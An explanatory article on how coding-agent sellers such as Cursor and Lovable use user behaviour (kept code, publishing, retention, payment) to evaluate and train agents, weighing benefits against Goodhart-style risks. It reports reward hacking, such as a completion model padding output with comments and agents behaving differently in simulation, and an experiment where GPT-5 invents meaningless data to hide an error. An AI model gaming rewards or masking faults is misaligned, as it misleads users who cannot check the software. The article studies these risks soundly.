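# Commercial conversion signals as training and evaluation targets for coding agents

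## From user behaviour to a score or a reward

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to write, run and change software over many steps at a user's request. Some coding agents, such as Cursor's, work inside a programmer's editor. Others, called app builders, such as Lovable and Replit Agent, are sold mainly to people who do not read code. These users judge the result by its preview, a running copy of the app beside the chat window.

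Companies that sell coding agents can see whether users keep the code, put the app online, come back the next month, or pay. A conversion signal is a recorded user action that the seller values commercially. Sellers use these signals to choose between versions of an agent, and some also use them in training. People disagree about what the agent gets better at as a result, because a user's action does not always reflect the quality of the software.

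### A booking site, from prompt to payment

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop asks Lovable for a site where customers can book a repair in any free half-hour slot, with an email to her for each booking. The agent writes the files and runs them, and a few minutes later the site appears in the preview. Lovable advises users in its documentation to check the work there by clicking every button, submitting the forms and trying the paths their visitors will take. She clicks on Tuesday at ten, sees a green confirmation and asks for a bigger logo.

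*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor has a language model read users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. Someone who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, and someone who pastes in an error message was not. *We Gave Our Agent a Vent Tool* (Verbeek, 2026) describes a similar judge at Lovable, which looks for users who ask for the same thing several times in a row or give up on a session. The stuck rate is the share of sessions that such a judge marks as making no progress.

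The seller would have more evidence if the user were a programmer. The editor would record whether the programmer accepted each proposed edit and, later, the keep rate, which is the share of the agent's code still in the codebase after a set time. The shop owner keeps all the code because she doesn't know which lines to delete, so her keep rate would be less informative.

When she is happy with the preview, she publishes the project. On Lovable this takes two clicks and is free, even with an empty balance. Publishing puts a snapshot of the project at a public web address, and the publish rate is the share of projects that users put online. Lovable first checks that the latest changes build and runs a quick scan of the database's access rules and the outside code the app relies on, but neither check confirms that a booking reaches her inbox. A failed build blocks publishing. By default the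 scan's findings do not, and she can press a button labelled "Publish anyway".

A week later the user comes back to block out a public holiday, so she counts towards retention, the share of users still active after a set time. Lovable meters the agent's work in credits, and its free plan gives five a day, up to thirty a month. She runs out halfway through a change and pays Lovable for the Pro plan, which includes a hundred credits a month.

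### Delay, noise and what the user has to know

| Signal | Typical delay | What moves it besides quality | What the user must know for it to reflect quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit accepted | Seconds | Length of the suggestion, programming language, time of day | How to read the code on the screen |
| Code kept | Minutes to weeks | Whether anyone looks at the code again | How to notice a fault and trace it to the code |
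| Project published | Minutes to days | Ease of publishing, how finished the preview looks | Which functions to try before going live |
| User retained | Weeks to months | Whether the user has anything left to build | How the software has done in use |
| User pays | Days to months | Price, credit limits | Whether the result is worth the money |

Acceptance data is quick to collect and plentiful, but acceptance is only weakly tied to value. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched 2,047 survey responses from users of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, to records of their usage. The share of suggestions that a user accepted correlated at 0.24 with how productive the user felt, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Whether accepted code was still unchanged between 30 seconds and ten minutes later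 was a weaker predictor, so waiting longer does not by itself give a better signal. Feeling productive is also not the same as being productive. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance, but later concluded, in *The road to better completions*, that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. It added a count of the characters that users accept and then keep.

Whether users keep an agent's code is informative about its quality only if someone has looked at it. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% ended up in a commit, a saved change to the project. The figure was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, but the researchers could not tell whether the agents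 had done better work there or the users had looked less closely. An automatic scanner found that those sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand committed lines, compared with 0.12 where humans wrote all the code.

Publishing, returning and paying suit app builders as signals because users can do all three without being able to read code. But users have to experience the software to judge it. The shop owner may not learn that her site loses bookings until a customer turns up on Tuesday at ten and finds another bicycle on the stand, long after the seller has recorded her publish. Retention and payment come late enough to reflect that discovery, but they also reflect much else. She may stay away because the site is finished. Whether she pays depends on the price, and Lovable tests pricing changes on new users first, as its head of growth, Elena Verna, told Metronome, a billing-software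 company. A renewal after a month also reflects every version of the agent she used in that time, so the seller will struggle to attribute it to any one change.

### Conversion, correctness and welfare

A seller trying to improve an agent could aim for any of three targets. Conversion is the commercially valued action. Functional correctness is whether the software does what the user asked when somebody uses it, rather than how it looks. User welfare is how well off the user is as a result, including any harms she has not noticed.

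Conversion does not always match functional correctness. An owner might publish a site that shows a green confirmation but never writes the booking to the database. She might also abandon a site because it looks dated, even though it handles every booking properly.

Software can do everything its owner asked for and still leave her worse off. For example, a booking site might take bookings and send the emails, but store customers' names and phone numbers where any visitor with a little skill can read them. The owner did not ask for access rules because she did not know they existed.

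Conversion can be a poor measure of user welfare even when the software is flawless. A site owner who finishes her site in one afternoon and never needs the builder again appears in the retention figures as a lost user. Another user counts as a success because he pays for four months while perfecting an online shop that works but sells nothing.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

When a seller uses conversion signals to aim at correctness or welfare, the signals are proxies, measurements that stand in for something important that isn't measured. Proxies lose information. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as compression, in which an evaluator gives different behaviours the same score. For example, a click on the publish button counts the same whether the site stores bookings or drops them.

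The loss matters more once somebody acts on the number. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people put pressure on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

If the proxy equals quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a version that scores one unit higher is better by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) units on average. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, a quarter of each gain in score is real on average, so the seller wastes effort but still tends to improve the product. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this depends on the shape of the error. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common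 than extreme values of the goal (here, quality), then among the very highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse result.

Optimisation can also change how the proxy relates to the goal. The shop owner publishes because the preview looks finished, and a preview usually looks finished because someone has done the work behind it. If an agent improves only the look, the preview's appearance is no longer evidence of that work, and averaging over more users does not fix the problem.

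### Comparing versions, tuning the harness, training the model

How much of this a seller should expect depends on how it uses the signal. Discussions of "optimising for engagement" often fail to distinguish three practices.

The simplest method is the A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions and compares their behaviour. Random assignment means the two groups differ only by version and by chance, so if more users publish with the new version than chance would explain, the new version caused the increase. GitHub ships a new completion model only when it shows statistically significant improvements with real developers, and Heule and Katz mention dropping a more expensive model for summarising context because a test showed a negligible gain. In these tests, engineers build both versions first and use the result to choose between them.

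Engineers repeat this comparison many times when they tune a harness, the set of prompts, tools and surrounding program through which a model works as an agent. A seller can rewrite the harness without changing the model. Engineers change an instruction, check the stuck rate or the keep rate, keep or drop the change, and use the result to write the next one. Lovable has automated part of this cycle. It withholds individual entries of its agent's knowledge base at random and, Verbeek reports, removes those with little or negative effect on project success or stuck rate.

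Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model acts with some randomness, each action receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions with a high reward become more probable. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified example from Cursor's autocomplete, in which a suggestion is worth showing only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The designers set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The model therefore learns when to show nothing from users' reactions, without a hand-written rule. The method needs reactions to the current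 model, so Cursor puts each new version in front of users and collects fresh data, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Training can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a reward by means its designers did not want. An early version of GitHub's completion model, trained by reinforcement learning, over-optimised for longer completions and filled them with comments, until the engineers penalised unnecessary comments. The model needed no intention to cheat, since comments raised the reward and training therefore made them more frequent.

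Optimisation pressure, roughly how hard a process searches for ways to raise a score, increases from a single A/B test to harness tuning to reinforcement learning. Each practice tries more alternatives than the one before and uses the signal to decide more of what comes next. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of this pressure on language models. They used a large scoring model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to predict its scores, and optimised against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they sampled n answers and kept the one a smaller model scored highest, the large model's score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the output has moved from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants. That score peaks at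 d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

Picking the best of n answers does not move the output far. The divergence (d squared) is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.19 for the better of two answers and 5.9 for the best of a thousand. In reinforcement learning, each step starts where the last one ended, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The formula does not carry over exactly to an A/B test, which picks one version for everybody rather than one answer per question, but the same limit applies because the test can only select one of the existing versions.

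Stronger optimization need not do more damage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true quality than picking the best answer did. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that the risk depends on where a scorer's errors lie as well as on how far a method can reach, and that a small edit to a prompt can be enough. In his example, an automated judge's pass rate for a system's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after a prompt revision that added vocabulary the judge rewarded, although the system's precision at identifying defects had not changed. By contrast, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that successive harness rewrites, selected on a numeric grade, lowered the agents' rate of reward hacking on a family of tasks outside the selection benchmark. The number of rounds does seem to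 matter. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), where agents improved code against public evaluations while the researchers held others back, the share of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

There are three competing views on what sellers should do with conversion signals. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* for optimising for user behaviour, because a model that cheats is less likely to satisfy people with real work to finish than to pass a benchmark. The opposing view is that when users cannot inspect the software, their behaviour rewards software that only looks finished. Michele Catasta of Replit argues in Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026) that sellers should combine evidence from users with direct checks on whether the generated app works.

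## The case for optimising what users do

People who want to optimise for user behaviour argue that the user knows what the software is for, while a test suite or scoring rubric is somebody else's guess at what that person wanted. Alibaba's Qwen team takes this view in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which calls users the most faithful verifiers of a coding agent's work. Cursor, which started with autocomplete, has published the most detailed account of a product that learns from what its users do.

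### Learning when to show nothing

Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. By 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day. Often no model could predict what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion distracts them. GitHub Copilot seems to have handled this with a second, much smaller model. Parth Thakkar, who reverse-engineered Copilot in 2022, found that the smaller model scored each situation using eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. In their post on Tab, Jackson and colleagues explain that they wanted Tab itself to learn when to suggest nothing.

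The 25% threshold in Cursor's simplified example comes from the ratio between two rewards. If the reward is a for an accepted suggestion and −b for a rejected one, the threshold is b/(a + b), so rewards of 0.85 and −0.15 would put it at Copilot's 15%. Users supply the acceptances and rejections, but Cursor's engineers decide how many rejections cancel out one acceptance. At a threshold of 25%, that number is three. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

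Cursor trains the model on these rewards with a policy gradient method. For each suggestion, the algorithm computes the change to the weights that would make that suggestion more probable, and multiplies the change by the reward. The average over many suggestions estimates E[R · ∇log π(suggestion | code)], the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. Here R is the reward and π is the probability the model gives to the suggestion.

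The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests did not change, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). A model that simply made fewer suggestions would have lost some good ones too. Most of the lost suggestions seem to have been ones users would have rejected, so in this case the change improved both the seller's metric and the programmer's convenience.

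### The person is harder to simulate than the computer

Cursor's Composer models carry out whole tasks rather than single edits. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments, each with a copy of a codebase, a task, a set of tools and some way to grade the result. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Cursor doing this in its main training run, using virtual machines that can each run a full development environment, including a browser. Cursor also runs a second copy of its backend so that the tools behave in training as they do in the product.

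Jackson and colleagues, writing about Composer, think this approach has worked very well but falls short in simulating the user. "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it," they write. A copied file system responds to a command as the original would, but a person might wait until her third message to mention something she should have said in her first, or lose patience and accept a mediocre result. Researchers can train another model to play the user, but the agent then learns from that model's mistakes about people, a problem that training on real sessions avoids.

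Models can also sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in each, according to Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He describes them trying tricks in the simulation to get a better reward, and skill at those tricks is useless to customers.

Cursor similarly complains in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* that public benchmark scores often track a model's real usefulness only loosely. In two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source projects, the median solution changes 7 to 10 lines. The median is 181 lines in CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions with agents. CursorBench's task descriptions are also shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks in the comparison.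 According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one CursorBench prompt consists of a pasted error trace and the word "fix". Nate Schmidt, who maintains CursorBench, and his team had noticed that public scores no longer matched how developers received new models.

This is good evidence against relying on public benchmarks, but weaker evidence for training on user reactions. CursorBench is itself an offline test, so a seller could respond by writing more realistic tasks instead.

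### Five hours from session to new weights

Cursor trains Composer with a method it calls real-time reinforcement learning. Each cycle begins with a checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) that is already serving customers who have chosen Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them. Software in the editor records how these customers respond to the agent's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards. It then uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights, producing a new checkpoint.

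The new checkpoint could still be worse in ways the rewards did not capture, so Cursor runs it through offline tests, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, the checkpoint goes live and the next cycle can start. The whole process takes about five hours. Even the leading advocates of behavioural signals use user reactions to determine the direction of training but do not release a model on those signals alone.

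As with Tab, frequent updates keep the training data close to what the current model does. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data is noisy, so progress requires large batches. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many sessions. Few sellers have enough traffic to collect such large batches several times a day.

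Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but a company that can release several checkpoints a day has many chances to add to them. Cursor does not report sample sizes, margins of error, or how many cycles the improvement took.

It is also unclear how well the first two figures measure software quality. Cursor has not published its reward formula, but lasting edits and satisfied replies are close to what it says it rewards. The figures show that training improved roughly what it was meant to improve. Some of the drop in dissatisfied messages may come from the shorter wait.

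Composer's feedback is harder to learn from than Tab's. A Tab user reacts to one suggestion within seconds, but a Composer user may react to a long session with a single message. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's training methods, Robinson (2026) says that a session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that an early error in reasoning and a late mistake with a tool can lead to the same failure. A reward for the whole session does not distinguish between them. Cursor therefore finds the point where the agent went wrong and gives a copy of the model a hint there, such as a list of the tools it can use. It then trains the original model to act more like the copy that received the hint.

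Feedback will probably take longer to arrive as agents take on longer jobs. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future users to check in every few hours or less often, which would mean fewer reactions. They also expect each reaction to be more informative, because the user will be judging a finished result.

### Kept code and the next message

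Cursor uses the same kinds of evidence to choose between versions of its harness. Heule and Katz measure the keep rate, the share of the agent's proposed lines that remain in the code, at fixed intervals. Missing lines count against the agent whether the programmer rewrote them by hand or told the agent to try again, since either suggests that the first attempt fell short. Heule and Katz also track speed, token use and the number of tool calls, but they say these aren't enough to tell whether the agent did a good job. To judge that, they use the keep rate and a language model's assessment of the user's replies.

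Asking users for feedback has two drawbacks, although it would seem simpler than inferring their opinions from what they do. Augment Code's *reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* says that asking people to choose between two answers side by side suits a chat product but disrupts coding. In a 2025 discussion that ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation and Agent-Based Development Tools* (2025) summarises, Cursor's staff noted that thumbs-up buttons over-represent the kind of user who clicks on them. Behaviour is a broader source, because everyone who carries on working leaves some evidence of what they thought of the last answer.

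The Qwen team tested how much a model can learn from that evidence. They collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at their own company worked with a coding assistant, and had a language model label each of the 535,737 exchanges. The labelling model had to cite the engineer's own words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It also recorded separately whether a complaint was fair, because an engineer can reject work that followed the instructions exactly. Leaving aside the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. When an assistant has done its job, engineers usually ask for the next thing without praising it. Most of the clear information is therefore in the complaints, and 56.6% of those were about errors in execution.

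The results depended heavily on how the team used the complaints in training. A baseline model trained to imitate all the recorded work equally averaged 41.8% across three versions of SWE-bench. Leaving out the work that engineers had criticised lowered the score to 37.2%, while giving that work 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%. A session that ends in a complaint still contains a lot of competent work, and a model that isn't trained on it loses the benefit.

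Span-KTO, the method that worked best, trains the model away from criticised work instead of ignoring it. For each stretch of work that drew praise or criticism, it computes r, the logarithm of the ratio of the stretch's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. Training minimises −λσ(β(r − z)) for praised stretches and −λσ(−β(r − z)) for criticised ones, where z is a running average, σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and λ and β set the strength. This makes praised work more probable and criticised work less probable. Because σ flattens at both ends, a stretch has less effect on training once its r is far enough from z. Neutral work stays in the training data for the model to imitate.

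With this method, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54.2% to 59.8%, and the score on an internal engineering benchmark rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. SWE-bench grades code by running tests, independently of the engineers' replies, so this result is better evidence than Cursor's A/B figures that learning from user reactions can improve functional correctness. The team avoided training a separate model to predict the engineers' reactions because they expected a stronger agent to exploit differences between that model's predictions and what people really want.

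A correction contains more information than a complaint because it shows what the answer should have been. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code completion model for Tencent Cloud on the code that programmers ultimately kept. When the model receives a request, their system records the text before and after the cursor and tracks the code that appears between them. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system treats that code as the finished answer. A larger model trims it to a length that a person can check in seconds, and the completion model learns to produce the trimmed version directly. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

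Dong and colleagues trust this signal because a professional is responsible for the outcome and will keep correcting the code until it is right. That is plausible for their users and for the Qwen team's senior engineers, but neither project included people who cannot read the code. Moving to another file is also a lenient test of whether code is finished, and the Copilot survey found that acceptance is only weakly related to how productive programmers feel.

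### Users who cannot say what is wrong

The argument has to be different for app builders, because the owner of the bicycle repair shop will not correct the agent's code and cannot report that a configuration value is missing. She can say that the emails still aren't arriving, or she can give up. Verbeek argues that this makes her behaviour especially important to Lovable. An engineer who hits an obstacle gets annoyed, fixes it by hand and returns to the agent for the easier parts, whereas someone who does not code often has to start again or leave.

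Lovable's stuck judge detects this kind of trouble from the conversation. *How Lovable self-improves every hour* (Verbeek, 2026) describes a case in which a user complained that a website lagged while scrolling. That first message did not count as being stuck, because asking for an improvement is normal. The agent changed the animations, and the user replied that the site was now jumpy as well as laggy. This did count, because the user was repeating the request and complaining about the attempted fix. After further attempts, the agent found the real cause, colour gradients on text overlaying the page, and the judge's label changed back to "not stuck".

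Lovable's engineers check the judge against hand-labelled conversations, and repeat the check whenever they change its prompt or underlying model. Verbeek considers the agreement high enough to trust the results but does not publish a figure. The judge could err in either direction. In particular, a user who quietly gives up can look like one whose problem is solved.

Lovable learns from the moment when a session goes from stuck to solved. The company groups similar cases, and a language model works out what the agent would have needed to know at the first request to go straight to the solution. The answer becomes an entry in a knowledge base that Lovable calls its Stack Overflow, after the website where programmers answer each other's questions. One entry covers apps that go blank because they contain two copies of React, a common library for building web pages. It contains a description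 of the symptoms, which determines when the system retrieves the entry, and advice for the agent. In the talk, Verbeek says that another agent usually reviews new entries and a person steps in when there is doubt, but in his later post he says that a human reviewer evaluates them.

When a new user sends a request, a small model checks the recent conversation for signs that the user is having trouble. If it finds any, a second step selects relevant entries, and a third condenses them into a short note that is added to the agent's context. None of this changes the model's weights. The note spares the new user some of the failed attempts that an earlier, more persistent user went through.

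An early version cut the stuck rate by 5% and raised the publish rate by 2%, according to Verbeek. The post does not state whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If 20% of projects were published before, a 2% relative increase would bring the rate to 20.4%, while an increase of two percentage points would bring it to 22%. Lovable treats publishing as a sign of success because it suggests that the user finished without hitting an obstacle bad enough to make her abandon the project.

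Verbeek also reports that users who get stuck early in their projects are four times more likely to leave the platform. For an app builder, this is the best argument that commercial and user interests coincide. When a user cannot get her booking form to work, she wastes an afternoon and Lovable probably loses a customer. Because Lovable wants to keep its customers, it has a reason to fix a problem that they could never have described.

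The figure does not measure how many users would stay if Lovable removed the obstacles. People with very ambitious projects, or with little patience, may be more likely both to get stuck and to leave. The two measures also overlap, because the judge counts giving up on a session as a sign of being stuck. Some association would therefore appear even if obstacles had no effect on whether users stayed. They very likely have some effect, but it could be well below fourfold. The shared interest also covers only failures that users run into while they are still building.

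User behaviour also reveals failures better than it explains them. Lovable partly fills this gap by letting its agent report obstacles to the company's engineers in free text. Early reports showed that certain files had long failed to copy because their names contained unusual space characters. Users' complaints about failed uploads could not have identified this cause. About a fifth of the agent's reports lead to a fix worth merging.

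### Choices that cost something

Economists often infer what people value from their choices rather than their statements, an approach called revealed preference. The same reasoning supports behavioural signals. A programmer who keeps bad code will have to maintain it, and a customer who renews a subscription gives up money she could have spent elsewhere. Approving a broken app has no such consequences for a grader paid by the hour or a language model with a rubric. The Qwen team similarly describes users' judgments as relatively robust because they rest on how useful the result was.

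The strength of this argument depends on what each choice requires the user to give up. Paying takes money and returning takes time, so both are reasonable evidence that the user expects to get something out of the product. Publishing on Lovable is free and takes two clicks. The user mostly risks embarrassment or lost business if the app fails in public, and a user who doesn't suspect a fault won't take that risk into account. By this reasoning, the publish rate is the weakest of the three signals, although it is the one for which Lovable reports a result.

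Cursor also argues that users help expose cheating by the model. Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from recording a user's action to calculating the reward could contain a flaw. But they think each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report, because users with work to finish are less likely to put up with a hack that could pass a benchmark. Cursor describes two hacks by Composer and says it dealt with both by changing how the reward works.

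Proponents of the argument write that if the reward truly captures what users want, then optimising it "by definition, leads to a better model". Critics of behavioural signals dispute that condition. A hack can only become a bug report if somebody notices that something is wrong, and a programmer reading the changes is much more likely to notice than a shop owner looking at a preview. The evidence must also reach the engineers by a route that the hack has not affected. For example, if a model has learned a trick that reduces complaints, counting complaints will not expose it.

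### From reported practice to training on revenue

Public accounts show that Cursor trains model weights on user reactions. Tab learns from acceptances and rejections, and Composer learns from a mixture of responses that Cursor has only partly described. Lovable, by contrast, reports the publish rate as a measure of whether a change to the harness helped, and Verbeek's post and talk don't describe a model that learns from publishing.

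Cursor's more recent account also gives users a less direct role. Robinson describes two loops. In the outer loop, Cursor's researchers use ratings, comments and A/B tests to identify behaviours that need work, then write evaluations and training tasks to match. In the inner loop, the model trains on those tasks. For example, researchers delete a feature from a working application, ask the model to rebuild it and reward it when all the tests pass. Users influence what the model practises, but its reward depends on the tests. Robinson does not say that Cursor has stopped using real-time training, and the two methods are compatible.

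Sellers have at least thought about signals closer to revenue. In the discussion that ZenML summarises, Cursor's staff considered whether users switch models and whether they leave the product. Lovable's *The model picker is a dead end* (2026) says the company's own models now handle a meaningful share of app-building work in production, but the company does not disclose what reward it used to train them.

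As of early December 2026, no seller appears to have published an account of training a coding agent's weights directly on publishing, retention or payment. Companies reveal little about their rewards, so some may be doing it privately. Training on renewals is also difficult in practice because it is hard to credit a renewal to any one version. At five hours per cycle, Cursor could release 144 checkpoints in a 30-day month.

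## The case that this rewards software that only looks finished

Users can react only to what they notice. Critics of conversion signals conclude that an agent trained on those reactions can gain as much from hiding a fault as from fixing it, and hiding it often takes less work.

### The missing column

Jamie Twiss made this case in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, a January 2026 guest article in IEEE Spectrum. Twiss runs Carrington Labs, which builds risk models for lenders. He wrote that older assistants tended to fail visibly, with a syntax error or a crash, while newer ones more often gave him code that ran cleanly but was subtly wrong.

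To demonstrate, Twiss wrote a short Python program that loads a table and tries to add 1 to every value in a column that doesn't exist. Python stops with an error message that names the missing column. He sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked them to fix it and return only the finished code, without commentary. The task was impossible because the fault lay in the data. A good answer would say so, or at least help him find the fault.

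In three of ten trials, GPT-4 ignored the ban on commentary and explained that the column was probably missing. In six, it wrote code that reported the problem if it could not find the column, and in one it returned Twiss's original program. GPT-4.1 printed a list of the table's columns in nine of ten trials and suggested that he check whether the one he wanted was there. In every trial, GPT-5 got rid of the error by adding 1 to each row's position in the table and storing the result as the new column. The program ran, but the numbers were meaningless, and anyone who used them in a later calculation would get no warning. Twiss saw a similar trend among Anthropic's Claude models.

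He suspects that training on user behaviour is the cause. The assistant's makers counted code as a success if it ran and the user accepted it. This worked well while most users could judge code. As inexperienced users arrived, models also earned credit for suggestions that removed an error by switching off a safety check or inventing plausible data. A beginner would probably reject GPT-4's answer, which leaves the program broken, and accept GPT-5's.

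Twiss calls this an educated guess and says he has no inside knowledge of how the companies train their models. His experiment shows what the models did with one prompt but not why, and training on automated tests, which also favours code that runs, could have taught them the same habit. GPT-4 gave its clearest answers when it ignored his instruction to return only code, so a model that follows instructions more strictly would look worse on this test. That can't fully explain the results, though, because GPT-4.1 returned only code and still pointed to the problem. OpenAI has since superseded all the models he tested, so the results are weak evidence about current products. The hypothesis about training doesn't depend on those models, and older work in economics supports it.

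### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests.

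Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest result concerns a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. The contract pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for punctuality. They assume that an hour spent on either task takes the contractor the same effort, that he is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and that the job is worthless if he gives no attention to detail. Under these assumptions, the best bonus is zero.

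With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns more by moving his next hour from detail to being on time. He keeps doing so until he spends no time on detail, and the job is then worthless. With a fixed wage, he has no reason to prefer either task, so he divides the hours he is willing to work as the homeowner asks. This holds even if the contractor does not mind risk, though aversion to risk is the usual economic reason for avoiding bonuses.

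The conclusion changes if the two tasks help each other. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus has the same sign as B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task gets harder. C₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes the other harder, which lowers the best bonus and can make it negative. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus rises. Software contains both cases. To show yesterday's bookings in the preview, an agent has to store them somewhere, so work on the preview also improves the database. Rules about who may read the customer table don't affect the preview.

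*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this reasoning to AI by treating a reward function as a contract. It concludes that designers who cannot reward every important outcome should sometimes leave out one that is easy to measure. For an app builder, this could mean not training on publishing, even though the company can count every publish exactly. But the contractor on a fixed wage is already willing to do careful work, while a coding agent without a publishing reward does whatever its earlier training taught it. The advice therefore works only to the extent that this training taught the agent to work carefully.

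Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model the agent's incentives with weights instead of wages. Suppose the designer gives the i-th aspect of quality a weight of wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ. After training, the agent behaves as if an evaluated aspect had a weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unevaluated one only (1 − λ)wᵢ, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. At λ = 0.5, the agent gives each unevaluated aspect half the weight the designer does.

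Wang and Huang prove that an agent puts too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation omits. The proof assumes that quality has several aspects, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that effort is limited and has diminishing returns. The shortfall shrinks if an omitted aspect tends to improve along with an evaluated one. They call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug, but their theorem does not establish that the shortfall is large.

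They also deny that a user's overall judgment covers everything, because of the compression described earlier. The problem grows as agents gain tools, because tools can also fail in combination. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs to get right, and one with twenty has 190. This argument is weaker than it first appears, because a single score would steer the agent well if it responded to every aspect in proportion to its value. The risk depends on how strongly the user's decision responds to each aspect, and some aspects may hardly affect it.

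### Quality that the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how much damage such an omission can do. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but she gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

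Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot optimises the proxy until it settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little further, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and raise the score. They point out that this need not be a bad outcome, since the omitted attributes might not matter much.

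The second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's loss has no limit. For any level of welfare, the possible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

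The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. If the proxy is the sum of the first two values, and no value can fall below zero, maximising the proxy raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls.

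Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models. The theorems describe a robot that pursues a fixed proxy to the limit, and a seller who runs a few A/B tests optimizes far less than that. They also require the proxy to omit an attribute completely. But the bicycle repair shop owner's decision to publish probably depends a little on whether bookings are stored, since she might test the form twice and notice that the first booking is gone. It is much less likely to depend on who can read her customers' phone numbers.

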